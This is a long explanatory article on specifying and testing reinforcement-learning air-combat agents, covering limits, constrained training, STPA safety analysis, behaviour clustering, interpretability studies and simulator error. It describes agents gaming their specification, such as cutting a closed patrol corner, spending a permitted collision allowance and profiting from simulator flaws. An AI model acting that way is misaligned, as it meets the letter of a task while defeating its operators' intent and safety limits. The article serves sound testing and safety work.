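| **Limits** | The aircraft never manoeuvres to within 500 feet of another aircraft. |
| **Conditions of use** | It fights one opponent at a time, in daylight, above 5,000 feet, with a working link to a supervising pilot. |
| **Measures** | In reserved scenarios it wins more often than the baseline tactic, and it breaks the 500-foot limit in fewer than 1% of engagements. |

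*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 Institute for Defense Analyses study by Porter, McAnally and colleagues, lists four things that testers of any system must identify: its tasks, measurable outcomes for them, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that support inferences across the conditions. They argue that testers must still take these steps with AI, but that the standard techniques for doing so are less effective. Their list has no separate entry for limits, an omission that matters more for a learning system than for a trained pilot.

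The limit in the table is "never", but the measure allows up to 1% because no finite number of tests can prove "never". If the true breach rate were 1%, testers would see 299 engagements in a row without a breach about one time in twenty. A clean run of 299 therefore supports a claim of "under 1%" with 95% confidence, provided the engagements are independent and representative. Supporting "under 0.1%" with the same confidence takes a clean run of about 3,000. The staff should choose the figure knowing how much testing it requires. They should also choose it before anyone has seen results, because a team that has just watched a tactic win 70% of its fights will be tempted to set a standard that the tactic already meets.

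### The closed corner

*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) gives an example of an order that only looks complete. Search is a test pilot and was the first in the US Air Force to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to work alongside crewed ones. In his example, an agent is flying a routine combat patrol inside a set area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route without much thought, but the agent may stop following the boundary and cut the corner to cover more ground.

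Search doesn't specify whether the shortcut crosses the closed corner or the open area next to it, and a different assumption fails in each case. If the aircraft crosses the closed corner, whoever wrote the order assumed that "closed" meant nobody goes in, even briefly on the way to somewhere else. But an agent that has only stopped getting credit for watching that corner has no reason to fly around it. The missing limit is "The aircraft stays out of the closed corner at all times, including in transit."

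If the aircraft stays in the open part, the writer had assumed, without saying so, that patrolling means flying along the boundary. The fix depends on why the aircraft was wanted on the boundary. If its job is to catch intruders, the writer should state that as the outcome, for example "detect within 30 seconds any aircraft that crosses the boundary", and staying in the open part may turn out to be the better patrol. If controllers have kept other traffic away only from the boundary route, staying on that route should be listed as a limit.

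The conditions of use may have failed too. Search suggests that an agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of another shape. Closing a corner of the area changes its shape, so "rectangular areas only" could be the most important condition for this agent, even though nobody would think to write it in a pilot's orders. He also counts the operator's attention as a condition, since someone intercepting an enemy fighter at full speed might be able to give the agent only one command every five minutes.

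Something similar happened in a real flight. The first time the autonomy software flew one of these aircraft, its task was to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a map area and choose turns that would keep it there. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He commanded a pre-planned heading because an unexpected turn could have led to a mid-air collision. He doesn't report that the aircraft left the area, so it may have met the task as written while breaking an expectation about turns that nobody had written into the task.

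Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents of all kinds, so that operators judge unexpected behavior on its merits and units share the fix without amending every aircraft's manual. He rejects a bare instruction to expect the unexpected as too vague to include. Operators can judge unexpected behavior on its merits only if they know the aircraft's purpose and what it must never do, which is a good reason to give the intended outcome and limits to operators as well as developers.

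The guidebook describes one way to find unstated assumptions early, which it calls operational modelling. Developers draw the mission as a storyboard and ask operators to check it. An operator who saw the aircraft cross a closed corner in the storyboard would probably object at once, even if they had never thought to write the rule.

### Penalties and constraints

Developers can build a limit into training in two ways. One is to subtract points for a breach, as with the collision penalty, but then enough extra wins can pay for it. The other is to impose the limit as a constraint, so that training looks for the highest reward only among policies that respect it:

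maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ kₜ ] ≤ d

The first part is the same expected discounted reward as before. The new term kₜ is a cost at time step t, which the developers define separately from the reward, and d is the most cost they will accept per engagement on average. Suppose kₜ is 1 at the moment the aircraft first breaks the limit and 0 at every other step. An engagement then costs 1 if it contains a breach and 0 if it doesn't, so the average cost is the probability of a breach, and the constraint becomes:

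P(breach) ≤ δ

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability. The developers could instead count every second spent inside the limit. An average allowance of 0.1 seconds per engagement would then permit a ten-second breach in one engagement out of a hundred, which may be far worse than a hundred breaches of 0.1 seconds each. The developers therefore need to choose what to count as carefully as they choose the allowance.

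A common way to train a policy under a constraint is to penalize each breach and adjust the size of the penalty during training. The penalty rises when the policy exceeds the allowed level of breaches and falls when the policy stays well below it. Developers therefore don't have to guess the right penalty, but they do have to justify the level of breaches they allow.

If a constraint allows some collisions, training can still trade collisions for wins up to that limit. Suppose, using the invented figures, that the developers constrain only collisions and allow them in 1% of engagements. The head-on pass collides in 10%, so the aircraft can't fly it every time. But a policy that flew the head-on pass in one engagement out of ten, and the baseline tactic in the rest, would collide in exactly 1% and score 0.32, slightly above the baseline's 0.30. Training would favour that mixture and use up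 the whole allowance. The penalty for a collision would settle at 2, where the two tactics score equally.

Setting the allowance to zero removes the mixture, but training can still only estimate the breach rate from simulated engagements, and the policy may break the limit in a situation that never came up in training. Test teams therefore add limits outside the policy. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes preparations for a July 2023 flight in which agents trained by reinforcement learning controlled the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. The developers had trained the agents to stay within limits, but the aircraft also had its own mechanisms to cap the agents' commands and switch the agents off.

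To decide whether a limit should be a penalty in the reward or a constraint, the staff could ask the commander how many extra wins would justify one breach. If the commander can give a number, as might happen with fuel use, a penalty accurately reflects that trade-off and is simpler to train. If the commander refuses to give one, the limit should be a constraint, with an allowance for breaches as close to zero as testing can support.

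### From the head-on pass to the offset pass

Now suppose that the developers add the 500-foot limit as a constraint that allows no violations. The limit comes from the peacetime training rules that Falco, the winning agent in the AlphaDogfight Trials, routinely broke. It rules out the head-on pass, in which the aircraft flies straight at its opponent. Training then produces the best policy that keeps the required distance, which is the offset pass, where the aircraft passes to one side. In the invented figures, every collision becomes a draw and nothing else changes.

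| | Win | Loss | Collision | Draw | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head-on pass** | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.50 or less, depending on the collision penalty |
| **Offset pass** | 70% | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0.50 |
| **Baseline tactic** | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0.30 |

The offset pass scores 0.50 whatever the collision penalty, so the developers no longer need to agree on its size. The example assumes that success stays at 70%. A real limit would probably lead to fewer wins, since the aircraft has to turn aside when it could still be firing. Developers can show the commander how many wins are lost by training with and without the limit.

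The limit should also restrict only what the uncrewed aircraft itself does, as the entry in the first table does. If it said that the two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other, a hostile pilot alone could break it by flying at the uncrewed aircraft, and perhaps no policy could satisfy it. A fuller version would also require the uncrewed aircraft to turn away when an opponent closes in, and specify whether the 500 feet is measured between the centres of the aircraft or their nearest points.

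Whoever writes the limit should also record the reasons for it, in this case training accidents and debris. A commander who wants to relax the limit in wartime can then see which reasons still apply.

### Finding an unsafe control action

The 500-foot limit doesn't tell testers which of the aircraft's actions might break it. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for working that out. It treats safety as a problem of control, so it can find accidents in which every component works as designed. Section 5.4.2 of the guidebook sets out four steps:

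1. Analysts list the losses that matter, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. A controller might fail to give the command, give it when it shouldn't, give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
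4. They work out why each unsafe control action might happen.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft designed to land on carriers. In their example, the software breaks off a landing even though the aircraft has too little fuel for another attempt. It does so because the crosswind it estimates from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude is too strong for a landing. The remote operator could force the landing, but has a report from the ground that the crosswind is fine and sees nothing about crosswind in the aircraft's feedback. The operator therefore expects the aircraft to land, and it may run out of fuel without any part having failed.

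For the offset pass, the losses are the aircraft and anyone hit by the wreckage, and the hazard is a separation of less than 500 feet. The learned policy sends turn and thrust commands to the flight computer, the sensors report the opponent's position, and a supervising pilot can switch the policy off. One command to examine is the turn that moves the aircraft to one side and holds it there. Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* describes an unsafe control action by its controller, type of error, command and context. An example for the invented aircraft would be "The learned policy stops holding its offset too soon, while the opponent is still ahead and closing."

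At least two causes are plausible. One is that discounting makes a quick win worth more, so training favours turning back towards the opponent as early as possible. If simulated opponents always flew straight on through the pass, turning early never led to a breach in training. The other cause is old data. An opponent that starts a 5 g turn towards the aircraft moves roughly 80 feet sideways in the first second and more than 300 in two, so a policy that holds exactly 500 feet using positions one second old might be only 420 feet away.

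The developers can write a requirement for each cause. The aircraft must hold its offset until the distance to the opponent is increasing. Some simulated opponents must turn towards the aircraft during the pass. The developers must train the policy to keep a larger distance, perhaps 600 feet, so that it keeps 500.

The supervising pilot can't be relied on to catch the error, because at a closing speed of 1,000 knots the last nautical mile takes less than four seconds. Switching the policy off could make things worse. On the XQ-58A, an automatic manoeuvre levelled the aircraft before the remote pilot took over, and the guidebook lists as a finding that this handover might not be safe. An aircraft that levelled its wings halfway through a turn away from an opponent could fly into the path it was meant to leave.

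The XQ-58A analysts treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would be enough. They found that the limiters capped the size of each command but could not stop unsafe combinations of commands, or a series of corrections that swung further each time. According to the guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures, all after the aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes.

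That is a good result for three sessions of a few days each, although the number of issues doesn't show how many would have caused an accident. STPA gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who takes part. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing it during design, because their system was already fixed when they did theirs and they could only work around some problems with extra procedures. Hobbs and six co-authors (2022) used STPA during design to identify safety constraints for a learned wingman in formation flight, which had a separate system to prevent collisions and keep it inside a permitted area.

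### Too narrow and too broad

Writing detailed requirements can go too far. The guidebook gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects, they contradict the requirement to grasp the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the requirement allows the arm to hit anything not on the list. They may instead delete the detailed behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with a general statement that doesn't explain what the arm should do.

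For the invented aircraft, "approach the opponent from behind" would be too narrow a goal. It describes how pilots often win today, and it would rule out the offset pass before training began. "Win air combat safely" would allow the offset pass, but someone could argue that it also allows the head-on pass, and no test could settle the question. The guidebook recommends stating what the system should do without saying how, unless the method is itself a requirement, and specifying the minimum capability needed.

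It is sensible to specify the outcome without prescribing the method, and to make the limits exact. Exact limits can still exclude tactics that some users would accept. The 500-foot limit, for example, rules out the head-on pass even for an air force that would accept the collisions. If each limit has a named owner and a recorded reason, someone can relax it deliberately when circumstances change.

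Some limits are meant to make a system predictable to friendly systems nearby. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon explore behavioural standards for autonomous systems, comparable to the procedures that human operators learn, so that systems from different makers can stay out of each other's way and line of fire. For example, a rule that an aircraft always passes on the right would help a friendly drone predict its path. The rule would help the enemy just as much, so it might be worth setting only in shared airspace.

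Conditions of use can also be too tight or too loose. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, suggest designing a system for a margin beyond its expected conditions of use, because performance may degrade near the edge. For the aircraft, that would mean training at closing speeds somewhat higher than the permitted maximum. They caution that a system may not be able to detect when it has reached the edge, and that how to check whether the chosen conditions are the right ones is still an open research question. The closed corner shows why this is difficult, since designers can easily add a margin to speed or altitude once they have thought of them, but they must first recognize that the shape of the patrol area is also a relevant condition.

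### What testers must secure by contract

Testers can't check any of these items properly if the developer withholds the software and its history. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary restrictions have turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the government obtain rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data that both produce.

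Paragraph 4.1.c of the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 lists what testers should help the program manager to write into contracts. It includes training and validation data, trained models, training settings, the developer's computing environment, safety documents and software emulations. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, but most of the list carries over. It does not mention rewards or training opponents, which a learned tactic depends on. A contract for the invented aircraft should give testers:

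- **Training records.** These include every version of the reward and constraints, the training settings, the scenarios used, and a log of the faults that developers corrected along the way.
- **Model versions.** Testers need each saved version of the policy with its trained parameters, including the earlier copies that served as opponents in self-play. Without them, nobody can find out when the offset pass first appeared.
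- **The simulator.** A working copy, with its version history and flight models, lets testers run their own scenarios and opponents.
- **Interface and safety documents.** These show what passes between the policy, the flight computer and the pilot, which is the raw material for STPA.
- **Adjustable limits.** On the XQ-58A, testers could not easily change the altitude and speed at which the aircraft switched off its agent, so the only way to test the mechanism was to fly to the real limits. They should be able to set a false floor at a safe height.
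- **Recordings from flights.** Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into the system, so that exercises and missions also produce evidence.
- **Rights to use all of it.** Testers must be able to keep the material after the contract ends and show it to outside experts.

The program manager should settle the mission goal, limits and pass criteria before choosing a developer, because the developer will have less reason to agree to them once chosen. Testers also need to run the simulator on their own computers. If they ran the reserved scenarios on the developer's network, the developer could see those scenarios and train the next version to pass them.

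## Finding and describing a new tactic in test data

A test report on the invented aircraft would probably start with its win rate, which could easily hide the offset pass. Suppose testers record 200 simulated engagements with a version of the policy saved partway through training, when it still flies the baseline tactic most of the time. The aircraft flies the offset pass in 24 of them, or 12% (all figures for these runs are invented). If the pass wins 70% of the time and everything else wins 60%, the expected win rate is 0.12 × 70% + 0.88 × 60% = 61.2%. With only 200 runs, chance can easily move the result by 7 percentage points either way, so the testers couldn't tell 61.2% from 60%. Shrinking that margin to 1.2 points would take more than 6,000 runs, and they would still know only that something had changed.

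Behaviour can also change a great deal without any jump in the score. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) proposes a way to analyse the logged behaviour of groups of agents, and cites the hide-and-seek experiments, in which the agents' strategies changed substantially while the reward curve stayed smooth. Two tactics can also have the same win rate but fail in different ways, as the head-on pass and the offset pass do.

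### What to record

To find a tactic, testers need a record of each step of each run, starting with what the policy observed and what it did. They should log the observations exactly as the policy received them, errors included, along with the true positions. If the aircraft passes too close because its sensors put the opponent 200 feet too far to the left, the true positions alone would make a sensor fault look like a reckless tactic. Testers also need both the command the policy issued and the one the aircraft carried out, since a safety limiter may have changed the policy's command.

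The probabilities that the policy gave to actions it didn't choose are also useful, as is the critic's running estimate of how well the engagement is going, if the developers kept the critic. If that estimate climbs as the aircraft moves to one side, the sideways position itself probably became valuable in training. When several aircraft fly together, testers should log the messages between them and when each was sent and received, because one aircraft's odd turn may be a response to another's message. Every record also needs the software version, scenario settings and random seed, so that someone can rerun the engagement.

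The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls this kind of logging cognitive instrumentation. Section 5.5.1 recommends building the recording tools into the system, displaying the data in a form people can analyse, and changing the test conditions to see how the system's decisions change. The main purpose is diagnosis. The same bad turn might come from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor, and a log of internal data can help testers tell which. The guidebook warns that the method is expensive, lacks resources, can produce more data than a team can handle, and may still leave an AI component unexplained.

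An aircraft that makes ten decisions a second for two minutes produces 1,200 rows of data, so 200 runs produce 240,000. Testers need software to sort the data first because nobody will read that many rows.

### Sorting the 200 runs

The testers first cut each run into segments, because a whole engagement may contain several manoeuvres and a few seconds of offset pass would disappear in an average over two minutes. They could start a segment when the two aircraft begin to close and end it shortly after the distance starts to grow again. To keep the example simple, they use only the first segment from each run.

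They then turn each segment into a short list of numbers called features. For air combat, these might be the closest distance, the sideways displacement at that point, the angle between the flight paths, the closing speed, and the aircraft's position relative to its opponent ten seconds later. Small choices in how the testers define these features affect what they find. For example, if they count displacement to the left as negative and to the right as positive, the software may split the offset pass into two unrelated groups, so they should use only the size of the displacement.

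A clustering algorithm groups segments whose features are similar. A common measure of the difference between segments a and b is:

d(a, b) = √ Σ ((aᵢ − bᵢ) / sᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of feature i in the two segments, and sᵢ is that feature's standard deviation across the segments. Dividing by sᵢ keeps a feature measured in thousands of feet from outweighing one measured in degrees. The testers still have to decide how close two segments must be to count as similar. They can repeat the clustering with several settings and trust the groups that keep appearing.

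To find out which groups are already familiar, the testers add recordings of known tactics, flown by crews or scripted agents, and see where these land. Experts then review whatever is left. The invented data might come out like this:

| Group | Runs | Closest known tactic | Result of expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 124 | Baseline tactic | Not reviewed |
| **B** | 47 | A standard defensive turn | Not reviewed |
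| **C** | 23 | None | 22 offset passes, and one run in which the opponent simply turned away |
| **Ungrouped** | 6 | None | Unusual starting positions, no repeated pattern |

The experts have to watch 29 recordings instead of 200. They then write a definition that a computer can check, such as "during a head-on approach, the aircraft moves at least 500 feet to one side and stays there until the opponent has passed". When the testers apply it to all 200 runs, they find 24 offset passes, 22 in group C and two in group A. The algorithm had put those two with the baseline because, after the offset pass, the aircraft finished the fight from behind, as in the baseline tactic.

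When several aircraft fly together, each may follow an ordinary path while the group does something new, such as using one aircraft to draw the enemy towards another. The algorithm in *Beyond Rewards* therefore clusters both the joint behaviour of the group and the behaviour of each agent. It works from logged data, so testers could apply the same idea to old recordings.

### The Army's pursuit game

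In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) at the Army Research Laboratory tried to characterise learned behaviour in a simple pursuit game. They used reinforcement learning to train three pursuers and one slightly more capable evader in an empty, bounded arena. The pursuers shared a reward whenever one of them collided with the evader, and the evader received a matching penalty. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 time steps each.

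The researchers then froze the evader's policy and tested it against five teams, running 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps against each. One team was the pursuers from training, and the other four were combinations of two hand-written strategies. A Chaser heads straight for the evader's current position, while an Interceptor heads for the nearest point where it can cut the evader off.

To describe the evader's behaviour, Sharma and colleagues divided the arena into a grid and counted how many steps the evader spent in each square. A 5-by-5 grid reduced each episode to 25 numbers, and they also tried grids of 400 and 10,000 squares. They then used principal component analysis, which compresses long lists of numbers into a few that preserve as much of the variation as possible. The coarsest grid separated the teams best, which they call counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that a very fine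 grid treats two almost identical paths as different.

The evader made wide circles against its training opponents, with an average radius of 0.75 to 0.85 in an arena that ran from −1 to 1. It circled more tightly against all four hand-written teams, at 0.50 to 0.55, in two distinct patterns. The pursuers from training collided with it 99,700 times, compared with 1,377 times for three Interceptors and 144 for three Chasers. The evader did not learn anything between these tests, so its policy already contained the tight circles.

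This matters for the offset pass because testers who record the aircraft only against its training opponents may miss some of its tactics. The collision counts are weaker evidence that the tight circles were a good tactic, because the hand-written pursuers did not coordinate and so may have been easy to avoid. The study also tested only one trained evader, and Sharma and colleagues say they need more data to confirm the findings.

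They also trained ten standard classifiers to identify the chasing team from the evader's positions, with accuracies of 96% to 99%. This is a different task from finding an unknown tactic, because the researchers knew which team had produced each episode and could label it. The position counts also discard the order of events, so clockwise and anticlockwise circles look the same. For an offset pass, the aircraft's position relative to its opponent would matter more than its place in the arena.

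According to the U.S. Army (2022), Sharma had since become AI coordinator at its Test and Evaluation Command, and the researchers planned to move towards a real Army environment with actual agents.

### What outlier search and experts miss

Section 5.4.5 of the Department of Defense guidebook recommends two automated searches. Outlier detection looks for results far from the rest, often using a z-score, which is a result's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Boundary search looks for conditions where a small change in input produces a large change in output.

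Outlier detection would miss the offset pass in the 200 runs. Suppose the sideways displacement is 600 feet in the 24 offset passes and zero in the other 176 runs. The mean is then 72 feet and the standard deviation about 195, so each pass has a z-score of (600 − 72) / 195, or about 2.7. A common threshold is 3, so the search would flag none of them. In this simplified case, outlier detection would miss any tactic used in more than 10% of the runs. It is better at catching rare faults and tactics that have just started to appear.

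Boundary search could help testers describe the pass once someone has noticed it. By changing the opponent's starting angle in small steps, they might find that the aircraft switches from the baseline to the offset pass when the opponent's nose points within 20 degrees of it. As the guidebook notes, both searches need a representative enough simulation. They can cover far more cases than a person can, but they don't show whether an unusual result is a clever manoeuvre or a bug.

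Experts can often recognise what a manoeuvre achieves. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two tactics that researchers identified by examining the agents' runs. Three pursuers tended to split into two groups and push their target against a wall, which the researchers called splitting up. Eight pursuers surrounded it in the open, which they called an ambush. A clustering program could have grouped these runs, but a person had to see what they had in common. Calling the second tactic an ambush also suggests that the pursuers planned it, which watching the runs can't confirm.

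Experts also judge by the standards of their profession. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports how controllers assessed software agents that issued instructions to aircraft, asking whether each agent had identified the relevant aircraft and had an appropriate plan for them. The controllers frequently found that the agents fell short of good controlling, and adjusted their trust accordingly. Such standards catch mistakes that no z-score would reveal, but they could also lead an experienced pilot to dismiss the offset pass as bad flying. Test teams could reduce this risk by withholding the result and asking experts to describe each manoeuvre before they judge it.

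Experts should also watch a random sample from the familiar groups. Otherwise, they will never see a new tactic that resembles an old one, as with the two offset passes in group A.

### Testing a description

A good description should predict what the aircraft will do in situations that nobody has tested yet. The testers could take 100 new starting positions and write down, before running them, which ones will produce an offset pass. Suppose the pass still occurs in 12 of the runs, and the description correctly predicts 10 of them but wrongly predicts a pass in 4 of the other 88. Its accuracy is 94%, only six points better than always answering "no pass". Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and the share of passes correctly predicted, 10 of 12, is much more informative.

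Testers can also remove a cue. If they have described the aircraft as reacting to the opponent's heading, they can replace the heading in the policy's input with one from another run. If the aircraft still flies the pass at the same moments, heading probably isn't the trigger. The substitute has to be physically compatible with the other inputs, because a policy may behave strangely when it receives a combination that could never occur.

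The results of removing a capability are harder to interpret. Suppose the testers halve the aircraft's maximum turn rate and it still flies the pass. The tactic may not depend on sharp turns, or the policy may have no information about the new limit. To find out which, the developers could retrain the policy with the lower turn rate and check whether it still flies the pass.

The best tests separate two plausible explanations. For example, the aircraft might move aside to respect the 500-foot limit or to make room to turn in behind its opponent. At a constant g-load, an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed, so going from 400 to 500 knots increases the radius by 56%. The displacement should therefore grow noticeably at the higher speed if the aircraft is mainly making room to turn, but change much less if it is mainly respecting the limit.

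Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar test inside a neural network. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Its developers had given it no explicit model of how the puzzle works. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, that could predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later step onto a square or push a box off it.

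They then altered that activity to see whether the route would change. In 200 specially designed levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path, and a pattern pointing towards the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer of the network they altered. With patterns from untrained probes, it did so 28% to 34% of the time. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for untrained probes.

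Bush and colleagues therefore have good evidence that this agent forms a plan and acts on it. But the puzzle is small and fully visible, it has no opponent, and the researchers had to guess in advance which concepts to look for. An air combat policy with noisy sensors would be much harder to examine this way.

### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

Reviewers may accept an explanation because it sounds right. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how often this happens. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing, a question that random guessing would answer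 correctly 25% of the time.

| Type of explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Video of a similar moment in training** | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| **Forecast of future rewards** | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| **Description of the next action** | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| **Image highlighting what influenced the next action** | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than chance on all four goals only with the videos. They thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the videos, but they were right far less often with it. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. With the highlighted images, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

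The participants were paid online volunteers who took a median of about 14 minutes to complete the whole survey, and some said the explanations or the task confused them. Fighter pilots studying a familiar kind of engagement might do better. But Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found poor performance alongside high confidence, so a test team shouldn't accept an explanation just because reviewers say it makes sense.

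Some explanations also rely on the reward's assumptions. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) compares the average reward for a simulated jet's chosen action with the rewards for its alternatives, over 1,000 episodes. When the jet chose to shoot, shooting had the highest reward, and the paper concludes that it was the optimal choice. This shows only that the choice fitted the reward. If the developers had forgotten to penalise collisions, the same method would rate the head-on pass as optimal.

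### Can people learn from AlphaZero?

People may be able to learn a tactic from examples even when nobody can explain it well. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched the network of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, for ideas that were absent from human games. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

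The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest direction that separated them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here v is the concept, zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at move t in the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity in a weaker line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps most entries at zero. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

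Most of the results were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They first removed the 97.6% of concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from example positions and use in new ones. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games represented those concepts as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or label for any concept.

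| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four players, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them, or they may just have learned to look for stranger moves. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions for the same length of time. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

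Such concepts may be harder to put into words. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. A description in familiar terms may therefore leave out part of what makes a learned tactic work.

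Chess is also an unusually easy case. The players have time to think and can make any move as precisely as the machine can. AlphaZero trains on the real game, so its ideas can't depend on a flaw in a simulator. A pilot might understand the offset pass and still be unable to fly it, or might learn a tactic that works only in simulation.

Even so, a test team could borrow the design to find out whether pilots can recognise the offset pass and predict what the aircraft will do next. With 24 recordings, it could show 12 to one group of pilots, then test them on the other 12 mixed with runs in which the aircraft flies the baseline tactic. A second group could spend the same time watching only baseline runs before taking the same test. If the first group predicts the aircraft's next move more accurately, those pilots have probably learned something about the tactic.

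## Checking that the tactic is not a product of the simulator

Heron Systems' agent Falco beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020, and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credited its "aggressive and precise maneuvers". The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, was more careful. Verdict reports that he mentioned "peculiar behaviours" in the fight and said the result did not rule out the agent "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, though he did not identify one. ExecutiveGov quotes him calling the move from the digital environment to the real world "a pretty important jump to make".

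The same doubt applies to the offset pass. The testers can now describe it and predict when the aircraft will fly it, but both their description and the pass's invented 70% success rate come from the simulator.

### Why training finds simulator errors

A tactic's score in simulation has two parts:

simulated win rate = real win rate + simulator error

Training responds only to the total score, so it reinforces a variation that wins through good flying and one that wins because the simulated aircraft loses too little speed in a turn. When an error makes a tactic look worse than it is, training drops the tactic. So even if the simulator underrates tactics as often as it overrates them, the winning tactic has probably benefited from errors in its favor.

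A simple model gives a sense of the size. Suppose that the real win rates of the possible variations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σᵣ, and that the simulator's errors follow a separate one, centred on zero, with standard deviation σₑ. On average, the share of a variation's lead that comes from error is:

σₑ² / (σᵣ² + σₑ²)

If σᵣ is 6 percentage points and σₑ is 3, the share is 9/45, or a fifth. If a variation then scores 10 points above the average, about 2 of those points would come from the simulator. If both are 6 points, 5 would. These figures are invented, and a real simulator could be worse. A single bug may add more to a score than any amount of skill, and under a bell curve such large errors are almost impossible.

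An agent also makes many attempts during training. The newsletter item *AI Versus Ace* reports that Falco flew 4 billion simulated dogfights, equal to about 12 years of experience. That would be more than ten dogfights for every second of those 12 years, so the 4 billion is probably a count of decisions, which Falco made about ten times a second. Twelve years of continuous fighting is still ample time to find a flaw in the simulator by chance.

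### Where the errors come from

The offset pass could profit from errors in at least five parts of the simulator.

| Source | Possible error | How the offset pass would profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics** | Aircraft lose too little speed in hard turns. | It gets behind its opponent too quickly after the pass. |
| **Sensors and delays** | The policy always knows exactly where the opponent is. | It can time its turn perfectly. |
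| **Weapon effects** | Shots arrive instantly. | It scores hits in moments too brief for a real gun. |
| **Opponent behaviour** | The opponent flies straight on through the pass. | It never meets a turn towards it. |
| **Scoring** | The engagement ends at the first hit. | It never pays for finishing in a bad position. |

The clearest example of a tactic that depended on the simulator's physics comes from OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, where agents rode on boxes. The AlphaDogfight simulator limited the virtual F-16 to turns and g-forces that a real one could handle, according to Verdict, which ruled out one obvious way to exploit simulated physics.

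The best-known case involving sensors, also from 2020, is Falco's perfect information about its opponent. This is a known simplification, but how many of Falco's wins depended on it is a separate question. Simulator timing can also produce misleading results. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that some decision software runs properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation may make it less realistic. If the simulator pauses the world while the policy calculates, the policy can in effect decide instantly, which it could not do in flight.

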